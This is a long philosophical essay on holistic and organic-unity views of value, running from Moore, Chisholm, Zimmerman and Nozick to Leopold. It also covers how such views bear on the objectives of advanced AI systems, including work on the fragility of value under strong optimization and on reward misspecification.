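# Holistic and organic-unity views of value as targets for advanced AI

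## What does it mean for the value of a future to depend on the whole?

According to holistic views of value, the value of a whole, such as a population or the entire future of a civilisation, need not equal the sum of the values its parts have in isolation. On these views, a future can be better or worse because of how its parts relate to one another, including how varied they are and how evenly good things are distributed among them. Most formal accounts of a good future are simpler. Each individual is assigned a number for how well their life goes, and the future with the larger sum is better.

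Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. At the start of the twentieth century, G. E. Moore argued that some wholes, which he called "organic unities", differ in value from that sum. AI makes the dispute practical because anyone who builds a system capable of shaping the far future has to decide which futures it should favour, or how to leave the question open, and the additive and holistic answers can be very different.

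### Welfare, final value and axiology

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. Being good for someone differs from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving was good for the giver is still an open question. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists that it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that it also includes things such as knowledge and friendship.

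Final value is the value something has for its own sake, not for what it leads to. Pleasure is the usual example, while money has little or no final value. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) argues that a thing's final value can depend on its relations to things outside it, not only on its internal features. People may value an original artwork for its own sake because of its causal tie to the artist, a wilderness because humans have never touched it, or a dress because Princess Diana wore it. So a value that depends on relations, including the relations that make up a structure, need not be merely instrumental.

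A value-bearer is anything a theory counts as having value, such as a life, an experience or a state of affairs. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It need not settle what anyone ought to do, since a person may think one outcome better and still think it wrong to bring it about. The best-known axiology for populations is the total view, according to which the outcome with more total welfare is better.

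### Additive and separable value

The total view is one member of a larger family. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define the family exactly. Let a population X record how many people live at each welfare level w, and write X(w) for that number. An axiology is additive if some value function of this form represents its ranking:

V(X) = Σ X(w) · f(w), summed over all welfare levels w.

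The function f determines a person's contribution from that person's welfare alone. If f(w) = w, the result is the total view. If f(w) = w − c for some fixed c, the result is a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds c. If f rises more slowly as w grows, the result is prioritarianism, which favours the badly off. If f(w) = √w, for example, raising someone's welfare from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the value of the world, while raising it from 9 to 12 adds only about 0.46. All these views are additive, so a person can reject the total view, even out of concern for the worst off, without accepting a holistic view.

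An axiology is separable if its ranking of two populations never depends on people who are the same in both. If a group Z exists either way, then X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Every additive axiology is separable, because Z contributes the same amount to both sums and cancels. But a separable axiology need not be additive. Tarsney and Thomas mention a rule that gives the worst off absolute priority. It is separable, but no sum of ordinary numbers reproduces its ranking, since in a sum enough small gains to the better off would eventually outweigh any loss to the worst off. Such cases are unusual, and most of the views philosophers discuss are either both additive and separable or neither.

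Average welfare is a simple example of a non-separable value. On the average view, one outcome is better than another if its people fare better on average. Suppose two people live at welfare 10 and a third person might come to exist with welfare 4. Adding the third person lowers the average from 10 to 8, which makes the outcome worse. But if 100 other people, all at welfare 1, also exist either way, adding the same person raises the average from about 1.18 to 1.20, which makes the outcome better.

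| People who exist either way | Average without the newcomer | Average with the newcomer | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 10 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 | 24 ÷ 3 = 8 | +4 |
| Two at 10 and a hundred at 1 | 120 ÷ 102 ≈ 1.18 | 124 ÷ 103 ≈ 1.20 | +4 |

On the average view, the newcomer makes the small world worse and the large world better, because an extra person raises an average only by faring better than the existing average, and 4 is below 10 but above 1.18. The newcomer is the same in both rows, and their arrival affects none of the hundred. On the total view, the addition is worth 4 in both worlds. Some philosophers take the average view's reversal as a reason to insist on separability. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) cites a theorem of Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some further technical assumptions, very few rules are separable.

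### Useful structure, welfare that depends on others, and value in the whole

Much talk about variety, community or balance in a good future is compatible with adding up welfare, because someone who says that structure matters may mean that it is useful. A society with many ways of living may learn faster and adapt better, and a believer in the total view can want variety for that reason. The Saturation View, a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill, developed with Tarsney, treats variety as good in itself, but Forethought's statement of it acknowledges that variety often has instrumental value as well. Forethought's *Better Futures* notes something similar in markets, where the world economy's gain from one more unit of a good depends on existing supply and demand. A full count of the effects on everyone's welfare already includes this kind of usefulness.

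Or the speaker may mean that a person's own welfare depends on the people around them. Aristotle thought that a friend's well-being is closely bound up with one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises reading this as dependence, so that my life can go better because yours does without your welfare becoming a part of mine. If two people would each live at welfare 5 as strangers and at 8 as friends, their friendship raises the total from 10 to 16. The increase comes entirely from a relation between them, but adding up their individual welfare still captures all of it, because the relation has already changed both numbers.

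A view of the world's value is holistic only if it makes the stronger claim that this value depends on structure over and above what each person's welfare contributes separately. We can test for this by holding people's welfare fixed and changing only what surrounds them. Suppose one world contains two friends at welfare 8 and another contains two strangers at welfare 8. If the world with the friends is better, although nobody in it fares better, then friendship adds to the value of the world beyond what it adds to the friends' lives. The average view also passes this test, because the newcomer has welfare 4 in both rows of the table, but adding them raises the world's value in one row and lowers it in the other. The structure that matters on the average view is just the pattern of welfare levels, whereas with friendship or variety it includes facts that no list of welfare levels contains.

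A view that values something besides welfare need not be holistic either. Suppose the natural environment has final value. Then a change could leave everyone slightly better off but make the world worse because it does great damage to nature. Forethought observes that this violates the Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. But someone who holds this view can still score the environment separately and add that score to the sum of welfare, so total value is still a sum.

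Whether a future's value is the sum of the values of its parts also depends on what counts as a part, so the kind of part always has to be stated. Many people think that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even when the moments in each add up to the same amount of welfare. If they are right, value is not additive across the moments of a life. It may still be additive across lives, if each life's overall welfare already reflects its shape.

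Philosophers also use "holism about value" for Jonathan Dancy's thesis that a thing's own value can change with its setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* contrasts this thesis with Moore's. A holistic view of a future does not require Dancy's thesis, because each life might keep exactly the value it would have alone while the arrangement of the lives adds to or subtracts from the value of the whole.

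### How a value can be the target of an AI system

People who work on AI alignment commonly describe it as getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that this description leaves open what or whose values are the proper targets. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), lists candidates that include instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily differ, because people give instructions that don't achieve what they intend, and want things that are bad for them.

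Designers can aim a system at a value in different ways. The most literal is to write the value into an objective, a function that assigns each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as large as possible. For the total view, the function would add up everyone's welfare, if anyone could measure it. For a holistic view, it would have to evaluate the whole outcome at once. A looser version of this approach describes the values in prose. In *Claude's Constitution*, for example, the AI company Anthropic sets out the values it intends its Claude models to have.

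Alternatively, designers can have the system learn the value from human judgements, so that nobody has to state it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the main techniques. Some infer an objective from what people do. Others collect human evaluations of a system's outputs, train a second model (a "reward model") to predict those evaluations, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) stresses that behaviour gives only incomplete evidence of what people value. The system could therefore fail to learn a holistic value that people sincerely hold.

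The remaining option is to let people decide what is valuable, with the AI's help. The AI might trace a proposal's consequences or make the best case for a view its users had not considered, but it would not maximise any final account of the good. Gabriel leans this way in arguing that the central task is to find fair processes for choosing values, not to identify the true moral theory and encode it. The *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* explains MacAskill's term "viatopia" as a temporary state of society from which people can guide themselves toward a near-best future. People can revise their choices only if the AI lets them, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* accordingly asks that Claude not undermine humans' ability to oversee and correct its values. Under this arrangement, a holistic value could shape the future without any machine having it as an objective.

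### Why small differences grow with scale

Two value functions can agree about nearly every choice people now face and still rank very different futures as best. According to Forethought's *Better Futures*, hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists currently give similar advice about how to help people, because money, health and education serve pleasure, desire and friendship alike. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds could face choices on which these theories disagree sharply. It might fill the future with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and have no friends. A hedonist would consider that future close to ideal, while an objective-list theorist would consider it close to worthless.

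The number of people alone can produce the same split. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at welfare 1 and compare raising them all to 2 with creating n new people at 1.5. If n is small, the total view and the average view both favour raising the existing people. Once n passes about 6.7 billion, the total view favours creating the new ones. The average view still favours raising the existing people, however large n becomes, because that brings the average to 2, while creating new people at 1.5 leaves it below 1.5.

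A capable optimizer makes such differences matter by searching out the cases where they are largest. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models optimization as a shift of probability toward the states of the world that a value function g scores highest. In one version, the probability of a state x is proportional to p(x)·e^(k·g(x)), where p(x) is its starting probability and k measures the optimizer's power. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent's value function matches theirs on the first three but gives the crash 1.0. If all four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% with k = 0, 31% with k = 1, 70% with k = 10 and 99% with k = 50. The error in the agent's value function is the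 same in each case, but it has little effect when k is low.

One wrong score in four is a large error, but Cross and colleagues also prove that in a continuous world the region of serious disagreement can be arbitrarily small and still contain the state that a strong optimizer ends up in. Caring about all the right things is not enough either. They describe a restaurant agent that, like the restaurant's owners, values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but at a different exchange rate. With strong enough optimization, it may give up satisfaction entirely for more meals. The proofs show that such value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues state explicitly. Experiments suggest a related danger. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a 2022 study, trained agents in simulated settings, including road traffic, on rewards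 deliberately made to differ from the true goal, and found that behaviour sometimes shifted abruptly as the models became more capable.

Omitting a value from an AI's objective can be worse than giving it the wrong weight. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes people care about. They find conditions under which it keeps drawing resources away from the other attributes until people are worse off than if it had stopped earlier. If variety has final value, an objective that records only total welfare omits such an attribute, and the likely result is a monoculture, a future made up almost wholly of copies of one kind of life or experience. Forethought counts that among the ways a future could lose almost all its value. But pursuing variety for its own sake could also lose a lot of value if the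 total view is right. Forethought argues that, on that view, the best uses of resources are probably so much better than the rest that a future misses most of what it could have achieved unless it devotes nearly everything to them. Pursuing variety would divert resources from those uses.

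## What is an organic unity, and do any exist?

G. E. Moore was certain that organic unities exist. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he warned that anyone who assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts will make gross errors in comparing goods. He thought that two good things can form a whole immensely better than the sum of their values, and that two bad things can form one much worse than their combined badness. He was even inclined to think that things that are neither good nor bad could make up something of great value.

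Moore's example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. A beautiful object in a sealed cave, where nobody perceives it, has little or no value. Consciousness on its own also seems to have little value, because it is present whenever anyone is aware of anything, even a blank wall, and being aware of a blank wall is hardly worth having. The wall is neither good nor bad, so it can't be what makes the value of that experience low. But Moore thought that consciousness of a beautiful object had great value, far more than the sum of the values of its two parts.

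A part of a valuable whole differs from a means to it. Buying a ticket may be necessary for hearing a concert, but only because of how the world happens to work, and the enjoyment would be just as good without one. The music is necessary in a stricter sense, since there would be no such enjoyment without it. Yet Moore held that a part can have as little value of its own as a mere means does. He compared the mistake of inferring that a part must have value because the whole does to inferring that each of two stones must be two because the pair is. A part, he wrote, "retains exactly the same value when it is, as when it is not" in the whole.

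Moore took the word "organic" from followers of Hegel, some of whom used it for wholes whose parts have no meaning apart from the whole. He thought that doctrine was self-contradictory and used the word only to mean that a whole's value differs from the sum of its parts' values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*, Idealists such as F. H. Bradley also believed that the two can differ. But they thought the parts' values dissolve in the whole, so nobody could calculate its value from theirs, whereas Moore's version still allows calculation.

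Moore proposed an isolation test for whether something has value for its own sake. We imagine the thing existing entirely alone and judge whether its existence would be good. He asked readers to imagine two worlds without minds, one beautiful and one ugly, and to judge whether the beautiful one would be better. He said it would, though he later seems to have changed his mind. Taken literally, the test is often impossible, since John's being pleased cannot exist without John or a time at which he is pleased. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, therefore adopts a revision by Noah Lemos, one of the main defenders of the principle of organic unities. In Lemos's version, we consider the state by itself, ignoring its causes, effects and surroundings. Philosophers who do this carefully still reach different judgments, which accounts for much of the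 dispute about organic unities.

### Malicious pleasure

Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain. Pleasure seems good, but many people judge that John's pleasure makes the world worse. Zimmerman gives John's being pleased a value of +5 and his being pleased at Mary's pain a value of −10, though he admits the numbers are arbitrary.

Moore had terms for the gap between the two figures. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he distinguished a thing's value "on the whole", which is its total value, from its value "as a whole", which is what the combination adds to the values of the parts. If two parts are worth a and b, and combining them adds c, then

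value on the whole = a + b + c.

In Zimmerman's illustration, the pleasure is the only part of John's state with any value, and it is worth 5. The state is worth −10 on the whole, so its value as a whole, c, is −15 (−10 = 5 + c).

Mary's pain does not explain the missing −15, because John's gloating would be just as nasty if Mary were comfortable and he only believed she was in pain. That version of the case also challenges the Pareto principle. If pleasure raises John's welfare, he is better off and Mary is no worse off, yet the world is worse.

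Roderick Chisholm, who developed Moore's idea, said that in such cases the whole "defeats" the value of a part. He contrasted defeat with outweighing. A pleasant walk that ends in a blister is good overall because the pleasure outweighs the pain. Both keep their values, and the total is what Chisholm called a mere sum. In John's case nothing bad accompanies the pleasure to outweigh it, but its goodness is still missing from the total. Zimmerman distinguishes degrees of defeat. If John's whole state were worth +2, it would only mitigate the pleasure's goodness. At 0 it would nullify that goodness, and at −10, its actual value, it inverts it.

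### Punishment, compassion and the two paintings

In Moore's example of retributive punishment, the crime and the criminal's suffering are both bad. Suppose the crime is worth −10 and the suffering −4, and that their combination adds 6 because justice is done. The total is −8, which is still bad but better than the −10 of an unpunished crime. So adding a second evil to the world can improve it, even if it deters no one. Moore saw no reason to think that the combination of crime and punishment is ever good on the whole.

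People who reject retribution will put c at zero and see no organic unity here. Sven Danielsson's variant is harder to dismiss, because it requires only the belief that punishing the innocent is worse than punishing the guilty. In one situation, Alf commits a crime and is punished for it. In another, Beth commits an equally bad crime and Alf suffers the same punishment. The crime and the suffering each have the same value in both situations, but the combination is worse when Alf is innocent.

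Compassion raises the question of whether a good world might need some evil. Moore thought pity for undeserved suffering was admirable in itself, and nobody can feel it without the thought of suffering. But the suffering can be imaginary, as when a theatre audience pities King Lear. Moore thought the pity was somewhat better as a whole when the suffering was real, but that the badness of the suffering always outweighed this gain. He concluded that an ideal world would contain no actual evil. The principle of organic unities does not guarantee that conclusion, which depends on how he weighed pity against pain. Moore himself granted that the principle could in theory justify an evil as part of the greatest good. Theologians have been quick to use this idea, which, as Heathwood (2013) points out in *Organic Unities*, would give a benevolent and all-powerful God a reason to allow something bad.

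Chisholm's best-known example contains no evil. It involves two exactly similar beautiful paintings and a beautiful piece of music. Contemplating either painting is slightly better than listening to the music, say 10 against 9, so addition favours contemplating both paintings (20) over contemplating one and listening to the music (19). Chisholm thought the mixed pair better because he held that it is better to combine unlike goods than like ones. According to Heathwood, critics reply that sameness is bad only for its effects, chiefly boredom. To test Chisholm's claim properly, we have to suppose that the second painting delights the viewer as much as the first did. Some people will still prefer the mixed pair, but I suspect fewer will, and it is hard to be sure that the thought of boredom isn't still influencing them.

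### Where the extra value sits

Moore had to place the extra value in the whole, because he believed that a thing's value for its own sake depends only on its internal features. John's pleasure might feel the same if he were pleased by a friend's good fortune instead. So on Moore's view the pleasure is worth +5 wherever it occurs, and the −15 has to belong to the combination.

Other philosophers think the value of a part can depend on conditions outside it. Kant thought happiness was good only in a person with a good will, and Christine Korsgaard has defended a reading of organic unities along these lines. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, defends his own version of this view by appealing to an essential link between values and reasons. On this reading, John's pleasure is worth −10 in its actual setting, not +5, and the whole adds no further value.

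Thomas Hurka showed that the two readings can always agree on overall value. Whatever amount c Moore assigns to the combination, his opponents can assign to one of the parts, so that something worth a on its own is worth a + c as part of the whole. The readings do differ over which attitudes are fitting. If a criminal's deserved pain turns from bad to good, as Moore's opponents hold, onlookers should simply be glad of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Moore's reading is more appealing here, because it leaves the pain bad and so makes sense of feeling both satisfaction and sorrow. His opponents' reading seems more appealing for malicious pleasure, since few people who watch John gloat feel that his enjoyment itself is something to be glad about.

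Campbell Brown defends Moore in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007). Atomism, which Brown considers absurd, follows from two assumptions: that a thing has the same value in every context, and that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Moore rejects the second assumption, while Dancy rejects the first. Brown objects that Dancy's approach multiplies values needlessly. It gives John's pleasure one value considered by itself and others considered as part of various larger things, and Brown thinks we need only the value of each thing considered by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits Brown with asking why, if John enjoys Mary's real pain, his pleasure should become bad rather than her pain become worse. Moore doesn't have to answer, because he attributes the badness to the combination. He can also keep his isolation test, which is unreliable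 if a thing's value changes with its context.

In *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, Fletcher (2010) replies that Moore's account is no simpler. In Fletcher's example, a man enjoys believing that a colleague admires him. The enjoyment is worth +5, and the colleague's actual attitude has its own value.

| Colleague's actual attitude | Enjoyment + attitude | Value on the whole | Added by the combination |
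|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 + 5 = 10 | +20 | +10 |
| Indifference | 5 + 0 = 5 | +3 | −2 |
| Loathing | 5 − 5 = 0 | −10 | −10 |

Moore gives the enjoyment a single value but has to evaluate a different compound for every attitude the colleague might have, whereas Dancy evaluates only the enjoyment but has to give it a different value for each attitude. Fletcher calls this a stand-off on simplicity and thinks Dancy's view may have the advantage, because people who hear about the loathing say that the enjoyment itself is worth less. The choice between the two accounts makes little difference to anyone who has to compare whole outcomes, because on both accounts the value of the enjoyment in isolation doesn't settle how much it improves the outcome.

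### Why organic unities resist measurement

Lengths add up. If we lay two rods end to end, the length of the result is the sum of their lengths. Value can behave like this only if it satisfies a condition called monotonicity. Write a ∘ c for the whole that a and c form together. Monotonicity then requires that

a is better than b exactly when a ∘ c is better than b ∘ c.

Any additive measure f obeys monotonicity, because f(a) is greater than f(b) exactly when f(a) + f(c) is greater than f(b) + f(c). Separability, the condition on populations from the previous section, has the same form as monotonicity, with groups of people as the parts.

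Erik Carlson has argued that typical organic unities violate the condition. In Chisholm's example, let a be contemplating one painting, c contemplating its double, and b listening to the music. Chisholm judges a better than b, but b ∘ c better than a ∘ c. An additive measure would need both f(a) > f(b) and f(b) + f(c) > f(a) + f(c), which no numbers can satisfy. Danielsson's example also violates the condition. The two crimes are equally bad, so adding Alf's punishment to each should produce two equally bad wholes, but one is worse than the other. This is a problem for Moore too, because his definition of an organic unity compares a whole with a sum. If values of this sort can't meaningfully be added, the −15 in John's case has no clear meaning. Carlson suggests that anyone who shares Moore's belief in constant values could define an organic unity as a whole that involves a violation of monotonicity.

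Letting the parts change value preserves monotonicity only if the right part changes. Suppose the music becomes better than the first painting when it accompanies the second. Then b is better than a in the very situation where b ∘ c is better than a ∘ c, and monotonicity holds within each situation. But the second painting might equally gain value from accompanying the music, or lose value by repeating the first, and either change would violate the condition again. The only reason to pick the music is that it saves the theory. In Danielsson's case the required change is stranger still, because punishing Alf would have to make his crime less bad than Beth's identical crime. It is much more natural to think that Alf's suffering is less bad when he is guilty, but that explanation violates monotonicity.

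The judgements also don't depend on what actually happens. Even if nobody ever punishes Alf, punishing him for his own crime would be better than punishing him for Beth's. A defender could answer that only things that actually occur have value. But then we couldn't say that Cecil's being happy now is better than his being unhappy now, since the two can never both occur. Comparing values across situations would let us say it, but would bring back the original difficulty. Without such comparisons, too few combinations exist in any one situation to fix an additive scale. Suppose b ∘ c is the only combination that occurs, and the order from best to worst is b ∘ c, a, b, c. Assigning them the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 respects that order but isn't additive, because 4 is not 2 + 1.

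Wholes can still have values, and we can rank them, but we can't find a whole's value by measuring each part once and adding up the results.

### Zimmerman's denial

Zimmerman agrees that John's malicious pleasure is bad but denies that it contains anything good. The bare state of John's being pleased, with its object left out, could belong to an innocent pleasure or a cruel one. Zimmerman holds that this state is too incomplete to be good, bad or even neutral, and calls it "evaluatively inadequate". John's being pleased at Mary's pain is complete enough to have a value, which is −10. On this view, it was a mistake to assign +5 to the bare state, so there is no difference of −15 to explain.

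Zimmerman thinks +5 seemed right because people confuse being pleased with being *just* pleased, that is, pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. Being just pleased may well be good, but John is not just pleased, so we can't infer from this that any part of his state is good. Zimmerman also relies on a principle that defenders of organic unities usually accept, that if something is good for its own sake, it is fitting to favour it for its own sake. He finds nothing to favour in John's gloating. Critics of organic unities have described the alternative, deploring the whole while applauding a part, as a kind of "evaluative schizophrenia".

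Defenders answer that defeat is familiar from other areas. If a ball looks red to you, you have a reason to believe it is red. If you then learn that you have an eye disorder that makes green things look red, this destroys your reason rather than outweighing it. Zimmerman accepts the example but says it supports him, because a destroyed reason is no longer a reason, whereas the pleasure in an organic unity is supposed to remain good even though the whole that contains it is bad.

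His proposal also needs a rule against counting the same value twice. John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10. His being pleased at her pain while sitting down contains that state, and is presumably worth −10 too. Perrine, in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman’s The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, illustrates the problem with a whole made of A, B and C. Of the three, only A has value, and it is worth 10. A with B is also worth 10, and so is A with C, so adding up every part gives 30. Zimmerman avoids this by adding only "basic" values. A state has basic value if it has value and none of its parts does.

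Lemos objects that incomplete states do have value. If we compare John's being pleased with Jane's being pained, leaving out everything else about both, the pleasure is surely preferable. And if it is fitting to prefer one state to another for its own sake, the two can hardly both lack value. Zimmerman answers that we prefer the pleasure for the sake of the more specific state that must lie behind it. Perrine takes up a similar example from Lemos, in which it seems right to prefer someone's performing a virtuous act to someone's performing a vicious one, even if we know nothing more about either. Perrine suggests that such states have an indeterminate value, somewhere within a range, instead of none. This works well for virtuous acts if all of them are good to some degree, but much less well for being pleased. If malicious pleasures are bad, the range for pleasure runs from negative to positive,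 and Perrine agrees with Zimmerman that such a range would be absurd.

Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman. Suppose Jane is pained at Mary's pain, and that her compassion is good. Her pain has a definite length and intensity, so nothing obvious is missing from its description, and it seems bad. Zimmerman once treated this case like malicious pleasure but now thinks that was a mistake. He grants for the sake of argument that Jane's pain is bad and looks for another part of her compassion to balance it, such as her experiencing an appropriate emotion. W. D. Ross had earlier rejected this kind of move, arguing that the relation between elements is not a further element. Zimmerman thinks this is less clear when the parts are states rather than objects. He admits that he has no positive argument that the values balance, but he knows of no good reason to deny it.

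Lemos (2019), in *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil*, defends the principle of organic unities against the charges that it is incoherent, that it leads to evaluative schizophrenia, and that its examples fail to support it. Zimmerman (2019), in *Organic Unities and the Problem of Evil*, focuses on evaluative inadequacy and argues only that Lemos's answer to it may not succeed.

### From single states to whole worlds

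Malicious pleasure is the weakest of the standard examples, because Zimmerman can explain its badness without finding anything good in it. Compassion is a stronger example, and so is Chisholm's mixed pair for anyone who still prefers it after setting boredom aside. Danielsson's case seems the strongest, because Alf's suffering can have the same length and intensity whether or not he is guilty, and boredom has nothing to do with it. Zimmerman could reply that undeserved suffering is a separate state that is worse than deserved suffering. But then the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole only because the description of one part includes the relation between the suffering and the crime, and nobody could assign that part its value by looking at the suffering alone.

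So the two sides often disagree less than they appear to. Zimmerman concedes that they typically evaluate the wholes in the same way, and doubts that the dispute matters much. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) explains when the dispute is only about how to count value and when it is about more than that. For example, Brown shows that addition can accommodate Kant's view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious, even though this looks like a clear counterexample. Brown treats the parts of a state of the world as statements that are true in it, and these can overlap. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both include the weaker statement "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that statement twice. Kant's view becomes additive when nothing is counted twice. Suppose "vicious or unhappy" has a value of −8,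 "vicious or happy" 0, "virtuous or happy" 2 and "virtuous or unhappy" 8. Exactly three of these statements are true for each combination of character and happiness, and their values add up to the value of that combination.

| The person is | Sum of the true statements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 0 + 2 + 8 | 10 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | −8 + 2 + 8 | 2 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −8 + 0 + 8 | 0 |
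| Vicious and happy | −8 + 0 + 2 | −6 |

The totals put the four cases in the same order Kant would. Brown shows that the same method works for almost any evaluation of complete worlds, so additivity of this kind rules out almost nothing. Nobody has independent views about the value of "vicious or unhappy", so we can assign it whatever number gives the right totals.

Additivity has real consequences only when the parts are what Brown calls complete, meaning that they could exist on their own. A bicycle pedal is complete, but redness is not, since nothing can be red without being some particular shade. John's bare state of being pleased is incomplete in the same way. A life seems to be complete, or close to it, because we can imagine a world that contains that life and no other. Anyone who evaluates worlds has to say how good that world would be. If value is additive across lives, the values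 of these one-life worlds determine the value of every larger world. Denying that a world's value is a sum over lives is therefore a substantive claim, and relabelling the parts can't remove the disagreement.

The examples in this debate do not establish that claim. Each of these wholes can enter a larger sum as a single unit, just as a life whose shape matters can enter a sum over lives, if the unit is large enough to contain the relations that matter. The unit is a single state of mind in the case of John's gloating, but it may have to cover two people and many years in the case of crime and punishment. If variety across all lives mattered for its own sake, the value of each life would depend on how similar it is to every other life, and no unit smaller than the world would be large enough.

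Zimmerman describes an extreme axiology on which only the entire actual world has final value, because every smaller part of it is too incomplete to have any. He doubts that this axiology is true. On his account, such a world would not be an organic unity, since it has no valuable parts for its own value to differ from. But nobody could find its value by scoring lives one at a time, so rejecting Moore's principle does not by itself show that the value of a future is the sum of the values of the lives in it.

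## Which patterns and relationships have been thought to make a world good?

If a world's value depends on its structure, we still need to know which structure matters. Moore proposed beauty. Others have argued for unity in diversity, the integrity of ecosystems, the order of events, and the relationships between people. Equality is also a pattern, but we can detect it from a list of everyone's welfare levels, while the other patterns depend on information that such a list leaves out.

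### Beauty that nobody sees

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore disagreed in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, where he compared his two mindless worlds, which nobody has ever seen or ever could. One contains mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars "combined in the most exquisite proportions", while the other is "simply one heap of filth". Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better. If he was right, beauty is more than a means to enjoyment, and it adds something even to a world full of people who enjoy it.

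Neither Moore's beautiful world nor his heap of filth contains any welfare, so if one is better, something else must explain it. But we can't compare them without picturing them, and our disgust at the filth may come from imagining ourselves there, even though Moore stipulates that nobody ever visits either world. A defender of Moore could answer that we also have to picture a stranger's lonely death to judge it bad, and its badness doesn't depend on our picturing it. But the death is bad for the stranger, while the heap is bad for nobody, and Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about whether anything can be bad without being bad for someone.

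Moore didn't rely much on this example. Later in the book, in the chapter "The Ideal", he conceded that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. He also imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of which is an illusion the person never discovers. Moore judged a universe containing only this person greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and companions were real. Part of the difference is that the second universe contains more good things, but he thought the person's false beliefs also made the first universe worse.

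These universes contain the same pleasure, so to rank them as Moore did, a hedonist would also need to know whether people's beliefs about their surroundings are true. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as part of welfare might not need any value beyond welfare, because they can say that the deceived person is worse off. Judging unseen beauty requires information about how things are arranged, not just a list of mountains and rivers, because in Moore's beautiful world nothing jars and each thing contributes to the whole. Still, someone who had scored a whole landscape for beauty could add that score to total welfare, as with the natural environment.

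### Unity in diversity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed a far more general pattern, in which the value of most things is their degree of organic unity. Unlike Moore, he used the term for the extent to which a thing unifies diverse material. Increasing either the diversity or the unity raises a thing's organic unity if the other stays the same. A symphony is both unified and diverse, while a single held note is only unified and a random string of notes is only diverse.

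Nozick argued that organic unity best explains how people already rank things. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) summarises his evidence. People rate artworks more highly when they unify different forms, colours and themes. They prefer scientific theories that account for many kinds of data, which is one reason to prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's. They also value human beings more than worms, whose bodies integrate a narrower range of parts. Nozick thought his theory could also explain why there seem to be many different values while philosophers keep searching for a single one, because unity is one value that takes different forms in different things, such as a painting and a life.

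The evidence for Nozick's theory is thin. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he cites some supporting work in each field but does not survey the rest or answer opposing views, and he never defines organic unity precisely. The theory also implies that some human lives are worth more than others, since some presumably unify more diverse material, and few of us would accept that conclusion. Nozick could fall back on his admission that organic unity is not the only thing of value, but then his theory would explain less. Hurka, in *Value Theory* (2014), accepts that a theory should unify values where it can without ignoring any that seem compelling, but he finds it hard to see how all of them could reduce to one. Pain is an obvious difficulty, since a lack of unity doesn't seem to be what makes a toothache bad.

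Another difficulty is that organised cruelty can seem to have a high degree of organic unity. A secret police force, for example, coordinates informers, clerks and guards towards a single end. Nozick thought that caring for something valuable unites a person with it, while destroying it is a kind of rupture, so he could reply that a full count would include the families and friendships that the police break up. But this reply makes an institution's value depend on its effects on everything around it, and we could apply it with confidence only to the world as a whole.

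To compare two futures on Nozick's view, we would have to know how diverse their contents are, how unified those contents are, and how much diversity is worth relative to unity. A hundred civilisations that never make contact may be very diverse but barely unified, while a single empire may be the reverse, and Nozick gives no rule for deciding which is better.

### The land as a community

Ecosystems are natural candidates for this sort of value, and *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* uses their degree of organic unity as a basis for valuing them. The best-known holistic view of nature is older. In *The Land Ethic* (1949), the American forester and wildlife manager Aldo Leopold judged actions by whether they tend to protect or damage the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community. He included soils, waters, plants and animals in this community, with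 human beings as ordinary members.

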